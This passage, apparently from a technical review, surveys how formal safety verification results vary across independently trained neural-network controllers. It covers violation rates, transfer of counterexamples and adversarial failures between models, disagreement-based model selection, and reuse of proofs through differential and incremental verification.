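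The largest spread between seeds comes from image classifiers. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits and stopped training each at 99.4% accuracy. They then used α,β-CROWN to check, for 100 images, whether any small change to the image could alter the answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points across the networks, while the share of images with a proof averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. This was the largest spread among the several sizes of change they reported. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was between 5 and 12 points. An image may lack a proof because the verifier stopped after five minutes, not because it found a counterexample.

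A training recipe can produce networks that pass verification much more often if training works directly towards a proof. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes networks that serve as safety certificates by separating the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. The training loss covers whole sets of states, and once it reaches zero, the certificate is valid. All ten random initialisations succeeded on every benchmark, while FOSSIL, an older tool, succeeded with seven of ten on one of the larger systems and eight of ten on another. These networks don't control anything, so the result does not give a pass rate for controllers.

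### From pass rates in a pool to a recipe

The 780 models in the Turtlebot pool come from only 156 training runs, 52 seeds for each of three algorithms, and the five checkpoints from each run are likely to resemble each other. The 24 PPO models that passed all three collision checks could have come from as few as five seeds or as many as 24, so between 10% and 46% of PPO seeds produced at least one such model. The two overall survivors may be checkpoints of the same seed. The totals are exact for this pool, but they do not support a precise estimate for the next training run.

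Both robot pools also exclude unsuccessful controllers. This probably makes their pass rates lower than those of all training runs, since a robot that never moves forward satisfies every collision property. The selected pool is still more useful, because nobody would deploy a robot that stands still. The colonoscopy selection was stricter, so its counts apply only to the best-performing controllers.

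The networks are tiny by current standards. Amir and colleagues used layers of 16 neurons, where earlier work on the same task had used 64, because the smaller networks scored as well and were quicker to verify. Large modern controllers could have higher or lower pass rates, and these pools can't show which. Many such controllers use transformers, which Marzari and colleagues list in their survey as an open challenge, partly because attention layers break the piecewise-linear structure that many verifiers rely on. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* compared robot-arm models trained from different seeds using only physical trials, without any proofs.

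Some violations may involve inputs the robot never meets. Amir and colleagues argue that without a map, a robot can encounter any combination of laser readings. That is plausible for seven distances, since someone could place obstacles to produce almost any pattern. It is less plausible for the colonoscopy grids, where the properties allow any brightness pattern within the stated ranges, including patterns no colon would produce. In one counterexample, changing a single square by 0.18 made the controller's choice safe again. A violation in such a controller proves that the property fails, but its practical importance depends on how many inputs are affected and how often they occur.

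### Violation rates

A verifier returns SAT whether a controller fails on one input or on half of X. Network B from the earlier toy example, whose unsafe term has weight c = 1, violates its property on 45% of the distances the property covers. With c = 0.11, it would violate the property on only about 4.5% of them, but the verifier would still return SAT.

The *violation rate* measures this difference as the volume of the inputs in X that cause a violation, divided by the volume of X. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), presented a way to compute it. Their program uses bound propagation and splitting, and continues past the first violation to add up the volume of all the boxes in which the forbidden action always scores highest. It splits undecided boxes down to a minimum size, such as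 the precision of the laser sensor.

The researchers applied this to six aircraft collision-avoidance networks that earned the same reward. The two properties were never to turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never to turn right when one is close on the right. They chose networks with violation rates from about 5% to about 50%, so the experiment does not show how common each rate is. On a set of dangerous encounters, the estimated collision rate ranged from 0.7% for the best network to 14.2% for the worst. The violation rate therefore showed differences between these networks that the reward did not.

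A violation rate gives every input in X equal weight, so it is not the probability of failure in use. Network B has a rate of 45%, but its robot never fails from the starting distances used in training. Corsi and colleagues call the rate an upper bound on the probability of failure, which holds only if the violating inputs are less common in operation than in X. This seems to be the case in their pole-balancing example, where the violating inputs lay in regions the controller rarely visited during 10,000 recorded episodes.

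Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) had earlier tracked these rates during training in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*. They trained controllers with five seeds on each of three tasks: balancing a pole, steering a Turtlebot and moving a robot arm. To save time, they estimated the range of each score over a box of inputs by sampling points in the box. In one comparison, the true range was 0.0091 wide, a formal tool gave a bound 11 wide, and 20 samples gave an estimate of 0.0063. On aircraft networks, the sampled rates were within one percentage point of the formal ones and took about a fifth of the time or less. The method is only semi-formal because it can miss violations between the sampled points, so it cannot prove that a controller is safe.

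Early in training, the controllers satisfied the properties on most of X because the robots hardly moved. As the controllers learnt the task, success and safety followed a similar trend. Around episode 25,000, the Turtlebot controllers began to take shorter routes closer to obstacles, and their safety fell while their success rate stayed high. The robot arm behaved similarly. For the pole, safety tracked reward, so how well the score indicated safety depended on the task.

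The later paper *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) compared four training recipes, all versions of PPO, on robot navigation, with ten runs per recipe and violation rates computed formally after training. With moving obstacles, the rate for driving forward at an obstacle averaged 0.09% for the best recipe (standard deviation 0.07) and 0.29% for the worst (standard deviation 0.1). The recipes clearly differ on average, but an individual run can be far from its recipe's mean. The worst recipe on this property was L-PPO, the constrained method that did better than ordinary PPO on colonoscopy, so a recipe's advantage on one task may not carry over to another.

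### Choosing a model by verification

A team can still find a safe controller when the pass rate is low. Amir and colleagues propose training a pool of models, discarding those that violate a property and choosing among the rest by efficiency. If future PPO models passed at the same rate as theirs and independently of each other, a team would need to train about 11 on average to find one that passed all three collision checks, and about 130 to find one that passed all six. Since collision queries take seconds, most of the time spent finding a model that passed the collision checks would go to training.

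Le and Cao argue against picking the best seed because doing so treats the seed as a setting to tune, and a gain from luck gives little reason to think the model has learnt the task's structure. They also split their 100 images into two halves and checked whether networks with more proofs on one half had more on the other. For digits the correlation was at least 0.97, but for Mars frost it fell as low as 0.31, so a lucky network could lose much of its advantage on new images.

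Their objection matters when the verified cases are only a sample of what the team cares about, as with 100 images. It has less force for a property that covers all of X, because a proof about the chosen controller is equally valid however many others the team rejected. But selection gives little evidence about properties the team did not check, because passing some checks made passing the others more likely in one pool and apparently less likely in another. Among the 260 PPO models for the Turtlebot, 24 passed all three collision checks, while about three would have passed if the results had been independent. In the colonoscopy pool, three L-PPO models passed all four checks, while about ten would have passed under independence.

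A team can try to repair an unsafe controller instead of discarding it. König and colleagues did this with 12 decision-tree policies for a car that must rock back and forth to get out of a valley within 200 steps. At first, none had a proof for every starting position. The researchers traced each failure to the starting positions that led to it, began half of the new training episodes there, and verified the policy again after each round. Within five rounds, 53 of 60 repair runs ended with a complete proof, compared with 46 of 60 when the extra training used ordinary starting positions. The average reward rose from 84 to 92.

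The same method raised the average number of steps proved safe for the pole-balancing trees from 64 to at least 93 out of 200, but it did not produce a full proof. Most runs ended when the verifier ran out of memory, and the average reward fell from 496 to 423.

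## Whether failures found in one model occur in others

Counting the failures in a pool of controllers does not show whether they fail on the same inputs. If they do, a counterexample from one can be used to test the others with little computation, and the cause is probably something they share, such as the training recipe or the task.

### Testing a counterexample on another network

Suppose a verifier finds laser readings on which the first warehouse controller drives at an obstacle. The team can then run the second controller on the same readings. If it also chooses "forward", that single evaluation proves that it violates the property too. If it turns instead, the team knows only that it is safe on those readings. For a closed-loop property, the counterexample is a starting state, so the team has to simulate a trajectory from it, or many if the controller or environment is random, but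 this is still much less work than a proof.

To prove the same property for another controller, the team has to run the verifier again or find an argument that extends the first controller's proof.

If a counterexample from one network does not transfer to another, that is little evidence that the second network is safe, as the earlier toy controllers show. At distance x from an obstacle, they move forward if f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.25) + c · ReLU(0.1 − x) − 0.01 is above 0. The property forbids moving forward at distances up to 0.2. Suppose the verifier returns x = 0.05 as a counterexample for the network with c = 1, and a second training run gives c = 0.15. At x = 0.05, the second network's output is 0.15 × 0.05 − 0.01 = −0.0025, so its robot stays put. But at x = 0 the output is 0.005, so the robot drives into the obstacle.

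If c is spread evenly between −1 and 1, 40% of runs would fail on a counterexample at 0.05 and 25% on one at 0.08, while 45% violate the property. The share of models that fail on a given counterexample is therefore a lower bound on the share that violate the property. It still makes sense to store every counterexample and try them all on each retrained controller before starting the verifier, since one failure is enough to reject a controller.

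### How often failures transfer

Most measurements of whether failures transfer between controllers come from security research on whether someone who cannot see a controller's weights could attack it by studying a substitute. These studies usually alter observations slightly and measure lost reward, not whether the controller violates a stated property. What the models have in common also varies between studies.

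Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, separated the effects of seed and algorithm. They trained controllers for four Atari games with three algorithms and one network architecture, using five seeds for each combination, and kept up to three of the best. Altered images did the most damage to the controller they were computed for, less to one trained by the same algorithm with another seed, and the least to one trained by a different algorithm. In most games, though, images computed for one algorithm's controller still lowered the score of another's significantly.

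*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) found that more than 70% of the alterations computed for one Q-network playing Pong also affected a second. The two networks had similar architectures and different random initial weights, but they learnt from the same stored experience. Ordinary training runs each collect their own experience, so their failures may overlap less.

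Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, defined failure as violating an explicit safety condition, such as staying upright. For each simulated robot, they collected states near one controller's normal path from which that controller later failed, then started the robot's other controllers from the same states. Each of a robot's controllers was trained with a different algorithm, so the results do not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the seed.

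For Hopper, a one-legged robot, 98% of the states that caused failures in the PPO controller also caused failures in the one trained with A2C, another policy gradient algorithm. Only 13% of the A2C controller's failure states transferred to the PPO controller. For the four-legged Ant, more than 78% of one controller's failure states transferred to every other controller. Transfer was less common for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

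The lopsided Hopper result would make sense if PPO failed mainly in states that are hard for any controller, while A2C also failed in easier ones. Random tests fit this explanation, since A2C failed from 1.29% of randomly perturbed states and PPO from 0.41%, but a directed search found more failures for PPO. Xiong and colleagues note that a robot may be unable to recover from some states, for example when its momentum will make it fall whatever it does. Failures from those states would occur with every controller, and retraining could not remove them.

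Recent studies have mostly compared models trained in different ways. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents that all learn a model of their environment but have different learning objectives. On a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, images altered to mislead one agent left the other three with roughly a quarter of the maximum score, and images altered to mislead another left the rest with a little under half. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) compared algorithms that learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. Images altered to mislead one model had a limited effect on others in an easy task, but in most cases such images still did more harm than random noise, especially on harder tasks.

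Failures found in one model can also transfer poorly to others because the search for them was weak. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compared models trained by supervised learning with models trained by reinforcement learning. Inputs computed to mislead the supervised models cut accuracy to below 10% in most cases, including for a reinforcement learning model. Inputs computed to mislead the reinforcement learning models left every model's accuracy above 40%. The reinforcement learning models had many failures, but the gradient-based search was poor at finding them.

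### Finding the shared cause

Sometimes the task itself seems to explain why failures transfer. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a test on 11 pairs of independently trained controllers. The researchers used recordings of one controller to learn what makes the task unsafe, then used this knowledge to disturb the other. The median safety cost was 1.03 times what it was when they used recordings of the disturbed controller itself, so they had apparently learnt more about the task than about one particular controller.

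Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced a failure to the training recipe. They trained five robots with PPO, changing only the seed. Each robot had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated person walked about on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The person's position was irrelevant to the task, and all five robots scored close to the maximum of 6 when the person took random steps. But robots often froze when the person loitered near the edge of the map.

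The researchers trained three simulated people against each robot to provoke such failures, then tried all 15 on every robot. The effects were uneven. One of the people trained against the fourth robot lowered the third robot's average score by 6.05 points, and harmed the second robot more than a person trained against that robot did.

A person who takes random steps covers little ground, so the robots had little experience of people in some places. Lim and Soh repeated the training with a person who kept going in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time. All five robots then averaged between 5.27 and 5.60 with each of the 15 adversarial people. The original training seems to have left every robot without experience of the same situations, while the seed affected what each robot did in those situations, so models can share the cause of a failure even if only some of them fail.

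Go programs from different developers turned out to have the same fault. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won by inducing KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to protect. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates greatly understated how widespread the fault was, because human players who learnt the strategy used it successfully against both programs and two others, FineArt and Sai.

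In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the architecture was responsible. They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained it to professional strength, but it also lost to ring attacks. They infer by elimination that self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, is a likely cause.

Their work also shows that a retrained model can pass every test built from old counterexamples and still have the underlying fault. After extra training on ring positions, KataGo never lost to the original opponent. But after further training, the opponent won 92% of games using a slight variant of the same strategy.

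Other failures depend on the seed. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robots that learn to insert a peg into a hole. With some seeds, the robot learnt to reorient the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but required precise timing and was prone to fail on real hardware. Controllers from other seeds transferred more reliably, so the team trained several controllers and chose the one that performed best with noise added to its actions.

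A training recipe can produce each type of failure at a stable rate even when the individual failures differ between models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports on language models trained by reinforcement learning to write code, with three seeds per recipe. On hard problems, the rate of failures from exceeding resource limits was 17.3% for one recipe and 8.7% for another, with standard deviations across seeds of about one percentage point. These rates do not show whether the models failed on the same problems.

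### Disagreement between independently trained models

Comparing models can also help when nobody has a counterexample, or even a precise property to check. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) proposes training several models independently and discarding those that disagree most with the others. Its premise, called the "Karenina hypothesis" after the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, is that successful models are alike, while each unsuccessful one fails in its own way.

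The method compares models over a set of inputs Ψ, which can extend well beyond the training conditions. The *pairwise disagreement threshold* (PDT) of two networks N₁ and N₂ is the smallest number α for which

d(N₁(x), N₂(x)) ≤ α for all x in Ψ,

where d is a chosen measure of the distance between two outputs. With the absolute difference as d, the PDT is the largest gap between the two outputs anywhere in Ψ. To find it, the researchers join the networks so that both receive the same input, then ask a verifier whether any input produces a gap of at least α. If one does, they try a larger α, and otherwise a smaller one, halving the range of possible values each time.

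A model's *disagreement score* is its average PDT with all the other models. In the experiments, the procedure removes the quarter of models with the highest scores, recalculates the scores among the rest, and repeats. It stops when the remaining scores are nearly equal or after a set number of rounds.

Suppose three toy controllers have c = 0, c = 0.05 and c = 1, and Ψ is all distances from 0 to 1. Any two of these networks differ only in the term c · ReLU(0.1 − x). The gap between them is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.1 times the difference between their values of c.

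| Network | PDT with c = 0 | PDT with c = 0.05 | PDT with c = 1 | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | – | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0525 |
| c = 0.05 | 0.005 | – | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| c = 1 | 0.1 | 0.095 | – | 0.0975 |

The network with c = 1 has the highest score, so the team removes it. The other two then have equal scores of 0.005, and the procedure stops. All three networks earn the same reward, but only the two that remain satisfy the property.

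In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) tested the method on three reinforcement learning tasks. For each task, they took 16 controllers that performed well under training conditions and differed only in random seed, then ran them in harder conditions to see which still performed well.

In Cartpole, where the controller balances a pole, the new platform was much longer than the one used in training. In Mountain Car, where it drives a car out of a valley, the researchers moved the goal farther away and started the car at speed in the wrong direction. The third task used Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. In training, Aurora started sending at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity, but in the new conditions it could start at up to 8 times that capacity.

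The last column of the table gives the chance that a random selection of the same size would contain no bad controllers:

| Task | Good in new conditions | Bad in new conditions | Kept by the method | Chance for a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 | 11 | 3, all good | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 12 | 4 | 5, all good | 18% |
| Aurora | 7 | 9 | 3, all good | 6% |

The method removed every bad controller on all three tasks, but it also discarded 13 of the 24 good ones. It worked on Cartpole even though most of the pool was bad. This is possible when bad controllers disagree with each other as well as with the good ones.

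The comparisons required a lot of computation: 48,000 verifier queries for Cartpole, 10,080 for Mountain Car and 24,000 for Aurora. Methods that needed less computation were less reliable. When the researchers estimated disagreement from 1,000 sampled inputs, the procedure sometimes kept bad controllers for Mountain Car and Aurora. A gradient search underestimated the PDT for 61 of the 120 Cartpole pairs.

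### Whether good models agree and bad ones differ

To test the premise directly, Amir and colleagues compared PDTs among the controllers the method discarded. Pairs of good controllers had a lower average PDT than pairs of bad ones on every task: 4 against 8.44 for Cartpole, 1.39 against 2.08 for Mountain Car, and 20.67 against 26.22 for Aurora. In a second set of Aurora controllers with longer training episodes, the averages were 9.32 for good pairs and 25.3 for bad ones. These results support the premise as a tendency, but the Cartpole figure is weak evidence because the method discarded only two good controllers there, so their average comes from a single pair.

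Good controllers can also act differently in the same situation. A robot may pass an obstacle safely on either side, and the simulated cheetahs trained by Hussing and colleagues earned high returns with different gaits. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single solution, so it may discard a good controller that uses a different strategy.

The choice of distance also affects which disagreements between networks are measured. For Cartpole and Mountain Car, the researchers measured the gap only on inputs where both networks push in the same direction. This can miss cases where one network pushes left and the other right, which may be the most important disagreements for safety.

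A more serious problem for safety is that bad controllers can behave alike. All 300 ordinary PPO controllers in the colonoscopy pool violated the same property, and the Go programs shared a fault despite coming from different developers. In the toy example, suppose the three training runs had given c = 0, c = 0.9 and c = 1. The disagreement scores would be 0.095, 0.05 and 0.055, so the procedure would discard the only safe network (c = 0) and keep the two that drive into the obstacle. Adding more seeds would not help if the recipe usually produced the same fault.

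Agreement is therefore evidence in a model's favour but not proof, and Amir and colleagues say their method cannot guarantee that the selected models are correct. In their reinforcement learning experiments, they counted a controller as "good" if it had a high average reward in the new conditions, which is a weaker standard than a proof of safety.

A team that can write down the property it needs should verify it directly, which involves one network per query instead of two. Checking two networks for disagreement is more useful for tasks like Aurora's, where the right action is often hard to specify in advance. When the verifier finds a large gap between the networks' actions, it also returns an input that produces the gap. Engineers can then examine that case and decide which action, if either, is acceptable.

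## When a proof for one network carries over to another

A proof about one controller can carry over to a second if the two agree closely enough on the relevant inputs. If both behave identically in a modelled environment, a proof about the first one's behaviour there also holds for the second. If their outputs are only close, a property carries over only if the first controller satisfies it by a large enough margin.

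### Identical behaviour

If two controllers induce the same Markov chain, with the same reachable states and transition probabilities, a model checker would do the same calculation for both, so any result about the chain holds for both.

A proof can carry over even when the networks differ. Networks A and B from the earlier toy example produce the same chain from the starting distances used in training, so every closed-loop property that holds for A from those starts also holds for B.

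To check whether two chains are equal, a tool has to run the second network on every state that network can reach, which is already a large part of verifying it directly. Comparing chains saves work when many controllers share one, because the model checker then needs to analyse that chain only once.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) looks for shared chains among 100 networks. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" when models make the same predictions but rely on different features of the data. In the task, a taxi picks up passengers and drives them to their destinations. The first job is always the same, and later ones are random. An episode ends when the taxi has completed a set number of jobs or run out of fuel.

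The model checker Storm computed an optimal controller for five jobs, and the researchers recorded the controller's action in every state of the model. They then trained 100 networks to copy these actions, a method called *behavioural cloning*, changing only the random seed. The networks produced ten different chains. Eighty-two networks shared one chain, in which the taxi completes five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 failed the requirement, and some never completed five jobs. A proof about one of the 82 therefore holds for the other 81, but the researchers had to build all 100 chains to identify them.

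The 82 networks differed internally. Some reacted more strongly to the fuel level, for example, and others to the taxi's horizontal position. To see whether such differences matter, Gross and colleagues took five networks with the same chain and required more jobs. The table gives the probability of completing all of them:

| Controller | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
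| Network 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Network 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any action that one of the five picks, best case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A sixth job takes the taxi into states that come after a five-job episode ends. The five-job results were correct but did not cover those states.

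The last row describes a *permissive policy*, which allows every action that at least one of the five networks would choose. Because the policy leaves some choices open, Storm can compute the highest and lowest probabilities of success over all the ways of making them. The 1 in the table is the highest probability, so some way of choosing among the allowed actions completes every job, although none of the five networks chooses that way when nine jobs are required.

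A guarantee for all five networks requires the lowest probability over all ways of making the choices, which Gross and colleagues do not report. Following a single network is one of those ways, so the lowest probability cannot exceed the weakest network's score. It is at most 0.5 for six jobs and is 0 for seven or more. For five jobs it is 1, because the networks agree in every state the taxi reaches.

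A high worst-case probability would be useful because it would apply to any controller, even one trained later, that always picks an action the permissive policy allows. The calculation would also be smaller than for the full environment, since the permissive model had 6,209 states and the full model had 72,064.

Behavioural cloning probably produces more agreement than reinforcement learning. All 100 networks learnt from the same correct answers, which covered every state of the five-job task. Separate reinforcement learning runs collect different experience and may reach different solutions when several are equally good. The figure of 82 in 100 is therefore not an estimate of how many controllers trained independently by reinforcement learning would share a chain.

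*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) reports a similar split among networks that nobody had trained. Two large language models each wrote the weights of three networks directly from a description of a taxi task. Storm confirmed that all six networks complete two jobs with probability 1. When Gross required a third job, four still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two succeeded with probability 0. The two-job task ends as soon as the second job is done, so verifying it could not have revealed this fault.

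The six networks also differed on a second property, which requires that, before finishing both jobs, the taxi never carry a passenger while it has less than four units of fuel. Four networks satisfied it with probability 1 and two with probability 0.

In another run, a language model wrote a network that met the fuel requirement with probability 1, even though the network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then edited the weights to correct the network's actions in the other states, which raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. Another round of edits, guided by the model checker's result, restored the probability to 1. The share of optimal actions counts states the taxi never reaches, but a single bad action on its route can break the requirement.

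### A bounded difference

Two controllers with different chains can still share a single-step property. Suppose the first network, f, satisfies the property with a margin m. This means that for every input x in X there is a safe action a whose score is at least m above the score of every unsafe action. Suppose also that each score of the second network, g, differs from the corresponding score of f by less than m/2 throughout X. Then for any x in X and any unsafe action b,

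g_a(x) > f_a(x) − m/2 and g_b(x) < f_b(x) + m/2.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

g_a(x) − g_b(x) > f_a(x) − f_b(x) − m ≥ 0.

So action a also scores higher than b in the second network. The same reasoning applies to every unsafe action, so the second network never chooses one and therefore also satisfies the property.

Networks A and B have a single output, and the robot moves forward when it is above 0, so the output can rise by up to the full margin without breaking the property. A's output is −0.01 at every distance from 0 to 0.2, so its margin is 0.01. B's output is higher by ReLU(0.1 − x), which reaches 0.1 at x = 0. That is ten times the margin, so the proof for A does not carry over to B, which in fact violates the property. With c = 0.05 instead of 1, the output rises by at most 0.005, and the proof for A covers the new network.

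The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If retraining raises every score by 5, the controller chooses the same actions, yet each score has changed by far more than most margins. Bounding the change in the lead f_a − f_b works better, because the lead can shrink by any amount less than m without changing the chosen action. This matters for controllers that turn scores into action probabilities. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two training runs can settle at different score levels.

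An ordinary proof may not provide a usable margin. It shows that no unsafe action has the highest score, but the best safe action's lead could be tiny somewhere in X. The team would have to verify the stronger property that this lead is at least m everywhere in X. In the Turtlebot study by Amir and colleagues, a PPO controller could pass even if "forward" led by as much as 4.8, so passing that check implies no positive margin.

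Closed-loop properties need a stronger condition, because the second controller may choose a different safe action and take the robot to new states. If the first controller scores its chosen action above all others by m in every state it can reach, the second controller makes the same choices, and the two chains are identical.

### Differential verification

To use the margin condition, a team needs a proven bound on the difference between two networks over all of X. The simplest method is to bound each network separately and subtract, but this ignores that both receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. Their ranges are −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, so subtraction puts the difference between −4.1 and 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

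*Differential verification* avoids this by tracking the difference itself through both networks, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron outputs h₁ in the first network and h₂ in the second, and the weights on its outgoing connection are w₁ and w₂. The difference it passes on is

w₁h₁ − w₂h₂ = w₁(h₁ − h₂) + (w₁ − w₂)h₂.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. Both are small if the networks are nearly the same. The ReLU step cannot increase the difference. If the final bound is still too loose, the tool splits the input range, as ordinary verifiers do.

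For networks A and B with x between 0 and 1, computing each network's output range separately and then subtracting bounds the difference between −0.75 and 0.85. Tracking the difference directly gives the exact range, 0 to 0.1, because the hidden units are identical and only one outgoing weight has changed.

Paulsen and colleagues compared networks with versions of themselves whose weights had been cut from 32 to 16 bits. The networks handled aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition. The team's tool, ReluDiff, proved the required bound on the difference in outputs in 745 of 842 cases, while two general verifiers each proved at most 413. For one aircraft property, ReluDiff processed 42 networks in under a minute, while the faster of the other two tools took more than six hours. On the largest digit network, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 bounds when every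 pixel could vary.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) improved the method by using shapes called zonotopes to track how each difference depends on the inputs. Its tool, VeryDiff, was typically more than ten times as fast as earlier tools at proving that two networks' outputs stay within a set distance of each other. On pruned networks for classifying particle jets, its median speed-up over α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold.

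However, Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences did not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class. Where the first network's two best scores are nearly tied, even a small difference between the networks can reverse their order. They therefore require agreement only where the first network is confident, meaning that it gives its top choice a probability of at least δ. The score of that choice then leads every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.9, the lead is at least about 2.2, so by the margin condition the second network makes the same choice if each of its scores differs from the first network's by less than half that, about 1.1.

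For a controller, this leaves out the inputs on which the first network is unsure, and some of those may be dangerous. The team would still have to verify the second network directly on those inputs.

In the worst case, comparing two networks is as hard as verifying one. Teuber and colleagues proved this for checking whether two networks assign inputs the same class, and earlier work had proved it for checking whether their outputs stay close. But differential verification is fast when it can exploit similarities between the two networks' weights.

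### Reusing an old proof

A team can also keep the old proof and check which parts of it still hold for the new weights. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, do this with the ranges that bound propagation computes. The old proof supplies a set S₁ that contains every possible output of the first layer, a set S₂ that contains every output the second layer can produce from S₁, and so on up to a final set that contains only safe outputs. The tool then checks that each layer of the new network maps the old set before it into the old set after it. If every layer passes, the new network is safe.

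These checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. If the check for one layer fails, the tool can enlarge the set after that layer and test whether a later set still contains the result. In the worst case, it has to verify the whole network again.

Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that steers by camera. They fine-tuned its network four times in succession but left the image-processing layers fixed and verified only the layers after them. Checking the new weights took between 4% and 38% of the original verification time. These percentages are based on only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the saving in total computation was smaller.

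A second approach reuses the way the old proof divided the problem. A verifier splits the problem repeatedly, by neuron or by input range, and these splits form a tree. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) start the new verification from the old tree, after removing splits that contributed little. In their small worked example, this cuts the number of bound calculations from nine to three.

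IVAN checks every remaining case in the old proof's tree of splits against the new weights and splits cases further where necessary. A positive result is therefore a complete proof for the new network, however much the weights have changed. A tree that fits the new network badly only makes verification slower.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft networks. In the best case, it cut the time from 76 seconds to under two.

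The same paper also gives a limit on how much the last layer's weights can change before the old tree might stop working. The limit is the margin divided by the product of the size of the vector that defines the property and the largest possible size of the last layer's input. In network A, the margin is 0.01 and the vector's size is 1. For distances from 0 to 0.2, the first hidden unit outputs zero and the second at most 0.1, so the limit is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. This is exactly how far c can rise before the property fails. The calculation does not apply if earlier layers also change, as they do when a network is retrained with a new seed.

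Old proofs also contain facts about particular weights, which are riskier to reuse. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that records combinations of neuron states it has shown to be impossible and skips them in later queries. This is sound under stated conditions because the network stays the same across queries. After retraining, a previously impossible combination may occur, so the verifier would have to prove each combination impossible again. An earlier tool, FANC, transfers bounds between networks, but only from a network to approximations of it and for a limited range of properties.

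### Small edits and new seeds

Most of these experiments compare a network with an edited version of itself:

| Study | How the second network was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulsen and colleagues | weights cut from 32 to 16 bits | 745 of 842 bounds proved |
| Teuber and colleagues | pruning | median speed-up above 300 on jet classifiers |
| Cheng and Yan | fine-tuning of later layers | 4% to 38% of the original time |
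| Ugare and colleagues | weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits | 2.4 and 3.8 times as fast |
| Ugare and colleagues | random changes of 10% to every weight | 0.57 to 1.05 times as fast |

The last row is the closest to a new seed. With random changes of 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast as verifying from scratch on all five image classifiers, but with changes of 10% it was slower on four of them. Independently trained networks usually differ by much more than 10%.

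The order of the neurons is another obstacle. *NeuroDiff* (2020), the successor to ReluDiff, requires layers of equal size and pairs the weights of the two networks by position. In separately trained networks, units in the same position may compute unrelated things. For example, swapping the two hidden units of network A gives a copy that computes the same function. For x between 0 and 1, tracking the difference between A and this copy with plain ranges bounds it between −0.85 and 0.85, although it is always zero. Bounding the two networks separately gives a tighter result, −0.75 to 0.75.

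Reordering the second network's units to match the first could make their weights similar, but only if the units have close counterparts, which two training runs may not produce. IVAN's tree has the same problem when it splits on neurons, because "neuron 3 is active" can mean something different in each network. Splits of the input range, which IVAN used for the aircraft networks, mean the same thing in both networks and might transfer better, but the tests with random changes did not include the aircraft networks.

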